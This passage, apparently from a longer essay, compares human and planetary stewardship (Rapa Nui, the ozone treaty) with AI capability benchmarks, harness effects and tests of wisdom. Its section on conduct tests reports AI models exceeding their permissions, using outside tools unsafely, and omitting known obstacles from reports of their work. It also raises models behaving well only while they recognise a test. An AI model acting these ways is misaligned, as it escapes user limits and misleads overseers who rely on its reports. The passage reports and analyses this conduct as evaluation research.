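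Rapa Nui is therefore a poor example of an intelligent people destroying themselves, but its habitat was still ruined. The palms and the native land birds disappeared. The islanders' skill at growing food among stones helped them live without a forest but did not bring it back. Their decisions are also hard to judge, because if rats ate most of the nuts, a family that spared its trees might only have delayed the loss.

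### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, protects living things from the Sun's ultraviolet light. In the late 1920s, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace refrigerator gases that could poison people or catch fire. Nobody foresaw that CFCs would harm the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift upwards until ultraviolet light broke them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling drastically each spring.

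Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it, and countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it originally covered. Many CFCs last for decades in the air, so chlorine levels fall slowly. The United Nations-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to their policies.

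Intelligence was necessary at each stage, since skilled chemists created the ozone problem and others discovered it. But intelligence does not explain why the Montreal Protocol worked so much better than other treaties. Ten years later, largely the same governments, with diplomats who were no less intelligent, agreed on the Kyoto Protocol to limit greenhouse gases, and world emissions kept rising.

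The incentives were very different from those in the token game described earlier, where a player who took less always lost by it. People could give up CFCs without giving up refrigerators, because a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals and could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted controls but came to support international limits in 1986. The American government also estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did so, mainly by preventing skin cancer.

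Staying outside the treaty was costly because members agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. From 1990 a shared fund paid for poorer countries to switch. Members could also detect cheating, as could the villages Ostrom studied. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell sharply.

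Climate change lacks several of these advantages. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so replacing them affects almost every industry, and much of the benefit goes to people in other countries or not yet born. Cheaper solar panels and batteries are making climate change more like the ozone problem. But the ozone treaty is only one success, so it is hard to know which of the conditions that helped it were essential.

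### An intelligent planet

In 2022 the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker proposed that a whole planet could be intelligent, meaning that collective knowledge could operate on a planetary scale and become part of how the planet's air, water and living things work together. On their account, Earth has an "immature technosphere", in which technology changes the planet without being guided by the effects. In a mature one, a civilisation would deliberately keep its activities within the planet's limits. They regard the response to ozone loss as an early example of this, although separate governments made the decisions. The idea extends Meadows's point, that people learn more slowly as organisations than as individuals, to a whole planet.

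Inference criticises the proposal for extending intelligence to things whose intelligence nobody knows how to compare, such as a jungle and a savannah. The review also objects to the word "mature", because organisms grow old after maturity, and species eventually die out or evolve into something else. It calls the idea an "adaptive useful fiction", a story that might help people to survive by inspiring them to protect the biosphere.

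If a planet counts as intelligent because it keeps itself habitable, using its intelligence to explain why it stays habitable is circular. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure that intelligence before they knew the outcome, for example by how quickly a society detects damage and responds to it.

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker compare how fast a civilisation's growth disturbs the climate with how fast the planet itself responds. That comparison could help predict which civilisations get into trouble, but it would work just as well without the word "intelligence". Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning about ozone and the treaty. A historian explaining why it did not take 30 would have to look at the evidence, the substitutes and the trade rules.

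## What AI capability scores show about judgement

Researchers can measure an AI system's ability before they know how its decisions turn out, which nobody can do for a civilisation. Developers publish benchmark scores with most new models, and several organisations combine such scores into one number. These scores are good evidence of how well a system performs the kinds of task tested, but much weaker evidence of judgement, because the test designers have usually already chosen the goal.

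### Combining benchmarks into one number

A benchmark stops being useful for comparison once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, 41 of them according to the *Overview* by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI presented the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners use similar statistics to compare students who took different exams.

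Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models get more capable:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one. By the formula, its capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 30 points apart. If a second model scores 73 per cent on the easy benchmark and a third scores 50 per cent on the hard one, the third is 20 points more capable than the second, although they never took the same test.

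Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and Epoch warns that an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other ECI scores. The same is true of IQ scores.

The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking. According to *AI #195*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November 2026 but was three points behind on another combined index, from the company Artificial Analysis. *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, from PYMNTS, reported that Fable led that index with 65 points. Epoch also notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very good in its own field. A model that knew more about lakes than any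 biologist but could not write code might therefore rank below one that could not help manage a fishery.

### A common factor among models

An index like this makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found this pattern in 591 models, using factor analysis as psychologists do. The benchmark results were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and one general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac put the usual figure for people at 40 to 50 per cent.

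Later studies have found an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks, and with a method that tends to give higher percentages. Even in that analysis, results on a set of short programming problems were almost unrelated to results on a difficult test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.04.

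This may be partly because the benchmarks resemble one another. Ilić and Gignac suspected that the similarity of their tests had inflated the factor. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence because they thought a system should demonstrate that on spatial as well as verbal tests.

Differences in model size could also produce a common factor. If psychologists gave vocabulary and arithmetic tests to children aged 4 to 16, the older children would do better on both, so the scores would correlate strongly even if the two skills were unrelated among children of the same age. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people with others of their own age, but studies of AI models usually combine small and large ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three related factors instead of one.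 The largest factor, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Two skills that each correlated with size at 0.7 and had nothing else in common would still correlate with each other at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7).

The factor still reflects a real pattern. Larger models tend to be better at both skills, so a buyer can reasonably use one score to predict another. But the factor is poor evidence that each model has a single ability it applies to every problem, because many separate processes can produce the same table of correlations as a single ability would, as Thomson showed for people.

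People also resemble one another in ways that models need not. Nearly everyone grows up with other people, gets hungry and learns from the consequences of mistakes, so one person's test score is some evidence of how similar people will behave. A developer can change one part of a model's behaviour and leave the rest almost unchanged, as Northen and Wang did when they trained a model to avoid irreversible harm.

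None of the factor studies tested how a model treats a habitat, so a strong general factor does not show that more capable models have better judgement. Even in people, general intelligence is nearly unrelated to myside bias. In the resource games, GPT-5 did worse as king than the older GPT-4o.

### The same model under different conditions

ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of benchmarks that began with Chollet's grid puzzles, shows how much a score can depend on the setup. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes compared with people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that this ratio is squared, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 per cent for that level instead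 of 10 per cent. The best models scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results and attributes the gap to the "harness", the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed older material when the record grew too long. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested several levels of reasoning effort with each:

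| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (per cent) | Provider Adapter (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its own reasoning preserved than at the highest setting when its reasoning was not preserved, and it cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3 per cent on the public games with the same two features turned on and 13.3 per cent without them.

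Both figures for Astra are correct. The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what customers can get from Astra with its maker's software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings acceptable if every customer can use them and testers report them clearly, but he objects to software built for the benchmark. Mixing the two kinds of result is a common mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

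Memory would matter at least as much in looking after a lake. A system that kept no record of its reasoning after each decision might treat every year's fish count as new and never detect a decline. With better records, the same model could detect the decline in the second year. Tests of how a system would manage a habitat therefore need to give it the memory, tools and powers it will have in use.

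A gain on one benchmark may also fail to carry over to a similar one. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. When one of these games combined its rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than the model it replaced. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Such training would be legitimate, but it would make the score a less reliable guide to performance on unfamiliar problems.

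ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and goals. It says the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests four abilities, including "goal-setting", but in these games that means working out the goal the designer chose. No ARC-AGI-3 result shows how well a system can decide which goals are worth pursuing, as a steward has to.

### Tests of conduct

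A capability test measures the best a system can do, while a conduct test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. Gignac and Szodorai make much the same distinction in people, between maximal capacity and everyday behaviour.

Tests of capability and tests of conduct need different evidence. If a model solves a hard problem once, without having seen the answer, it can solve that problem. One well-behaved run proves very little, because the model may misbehave in the next. If it breaks a rule in 1 per cent of runs, testers who watch 100 runs have a 37 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Conduct is also easier to fake, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, whereas it cannot pretend to solve a problem that is too hard for it.

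Alongside GPT-6 Astra's capability scores, OpenAI described a test of whether a model will go beyond its permissions when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also less reliable at reporting what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,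 as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope.

If OpenAI had looked only at capability, it would have had a good reason to release the model. The capability and conduct results may have a common cause. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to stop before finishing a task, and Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles without also making it exceed its permissions. Persistence would raise a model's score on difficult tasks and could lower its score for conduct.

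OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work. OpenAI's safety report covered conduct separately from dangerous capabilities. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model resembled GPT-6 Astra on most conduct tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

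OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned authorised limits and honest reporting, not habitats. An agent that behaved well in this sense could still harm a habitat. If a company authorised it to take 15 tonnes of fish a year from the village's lake, it would empty the lake in the eighth year without exceeding its authority, and would report every catch accurately. Staying within limits protects a habitat only if whoever sets the limits has good judgement.

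### Measuring wisdom in machines

Some researchers want to test judgement more directly. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems have become smarter without becoming wiser to the same degree. One of them is Igor Grossmann, whose work on wise reasoning in people appeared earlier. They define wisdom by its use on "intractable" problems, which no calculation can settle. The values at stake may have no common scale, the possible outcomes may be impossible to list, or the situation may keep changing in ways that make past data misleading. A manager choosing between a village's income and a native trout, while a changing climate alters how fast the fish grow, faces all of these difficulties.

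On their account, wise people have two kinds of strategy for such problems. Some deal with the problem itself, such as a rule of thumb to avoid the worst case. Others are "metacognitive", which means they manage the person's own thinking, and include recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for other points of view and noticing when a familiar rule no longer fits.

Johnson and colleagues think that a benchmark for wisdom should give plenty of context and mark the reasoning as well as the outcome. The lake shows why marking the outcome alone is not enough. A biologist counts 50 tonnes of fish, and two systems recommend a yearly catch. The first recommends 10 tonnes, the most that 50 tonnes of fish can replace in a year. The second recommends 9, because the count may be wrong. If the count is right, the first system does better, since its village catches an extra tonne every year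 and the stock stays at 50. If the lake holds only 45 tonnes, a catch of 10 slightly exceeds the growth, and the stock falls faster each year until it collapses. A catch of 9 would let it recover to about 66 tonnes. The second system reasoned more wisely in both cases, even though its result was worse when the count was right.

Johnson and colleagues suggest starting such a benchmark with the tasks that Grossmann and others give to people. Because the original tasks probably appear in training data, researchers would have to write new ones. Other AI models could mark the answers if their marks agreed with those of human raters. Johnson and colleagues also want to include decisions that an AI agent may face, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request.

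They propose a benchmark but report no scores. Northen and Wang's test of irreversible harm is closer to judgement about habitats and has results, but it is already too easy for the best models. A harder version would need cases where the harm is less obvious or where the system must give up more to avoid it.

Johnson and colleagues hope wiser machines would also be kinder, because people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good. But this is a correlation among people, who usually already have some sympathy for others. A company planning to empty a lake could also benefit from recognising the limits of its knowledge and anticipating what the villagers will do. Johnson and colleagues list the possible malicious use of wise AI as an open question.

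### Difficulties with testing judgement

Someone has to decide which answers count as wise. Johnson and colleagues ask whether an AI system should increase people's average welfare, increase the total or care for the whole biosphere, and they note that today's values may be wrong. They would therefore train systems in good ways of reasoning instead of a fixed set of values. This avoids some disputes, but choosing the ways of reasoning also involves values. One of their examples is a bias towards inaction when an action might do harm. In the fishing village, households were already taking too many fish, so a manager who hesitated to impose a limit for fear of harming the households would let the stock collapse.

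Test designers could avoid the dispute by stating the aim. For example, they could ask for the best way to save the native trout and mark each plan on how well it would work. People who care more about the village than the trout could agree with those marks, but the test would then measure capability rather than judgement. If the designers leave the aim open, they learn more about a system's priorities, but the marks depend on the designers' own priorities. They could at least publish separate marks from raters with different values. A plan that fishermen, conservationists and animal-welfare groups all rated highly would be more impressive than one with a high average from a single group.

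A system may also be able to state the wise answer without acting on it, as happened when GPT-4o-mini played the king. A written test of wisdom would not detect this, and as models improve, they may score higher just by learning what raters like to read. A better test would give the system a real task, such as ordering boats for a fishing company, include data on the declining fish stock somewhere in the records, and check what the system orders.

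The hardest part of testing this kind of judgement is the wait for the result. In the lake that really holds 45 tonnes, a catch of 10 tonnes a year leaves almost 44 tonnes after ten years and about 42 after twenty. The lake does not fail until the 48th year, long after people have stopped using the system that recommended the catch. Researchers can simulate those 48 years in a fraction of a second, but they have to assume a growth formula that a real lake may not follow. They can also test systems on past cases with known outcomes, such as fisheries that collapsed, though those outcomes may be in a model's training data.

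Johnson and colleagues accept that no advance test can replace experience of a system in the world, and conclude that society should adopt such systems slowly. Slow adoption is sensible for mistakes that show up within a few years. It is less helpful for the lake, where two decades of careful trials would have revealed a loss of only about 3 tonnes.

### Keeping capability scores free of values

Capability scores leave out judgement, but an index that combined the two could hide differences in how much damage systems can do. Suppose an index multiplied capability, scored out of 100, by the share of tests in which a system behaved well. A system with a capability of 90 that behaved well in half the tests would get 45, and so would a system with a capability of 50 that behaved well in 90% of them. The first could do far more damage, but a regulator who saw only the index could not tell them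 apart.

Separate scores are also easier to keep up to date. A developer can change a model's conduct by retraining it, and a customer can change it with new instructions, but its knowledge of fish stays much the same. People who disagree about what a lake is for can still agree on how well a model predicts the fish stock, which gives them some common facts to argue from.

Capability scores already reflect some value judgements. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, widely used and "economically valuable", so work that nobody pays for, such as conserving a little-known species of trout, is less likely to be included. Epoch also acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks. If a well-known index included forecasts of fish stocks and forest regrowth, developers would have more reason to make their models better at them. Better forecasts would help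 people who want to protect a habitat, but they would be equally useful to a company planning to fish a stock to exhaustion for profit.
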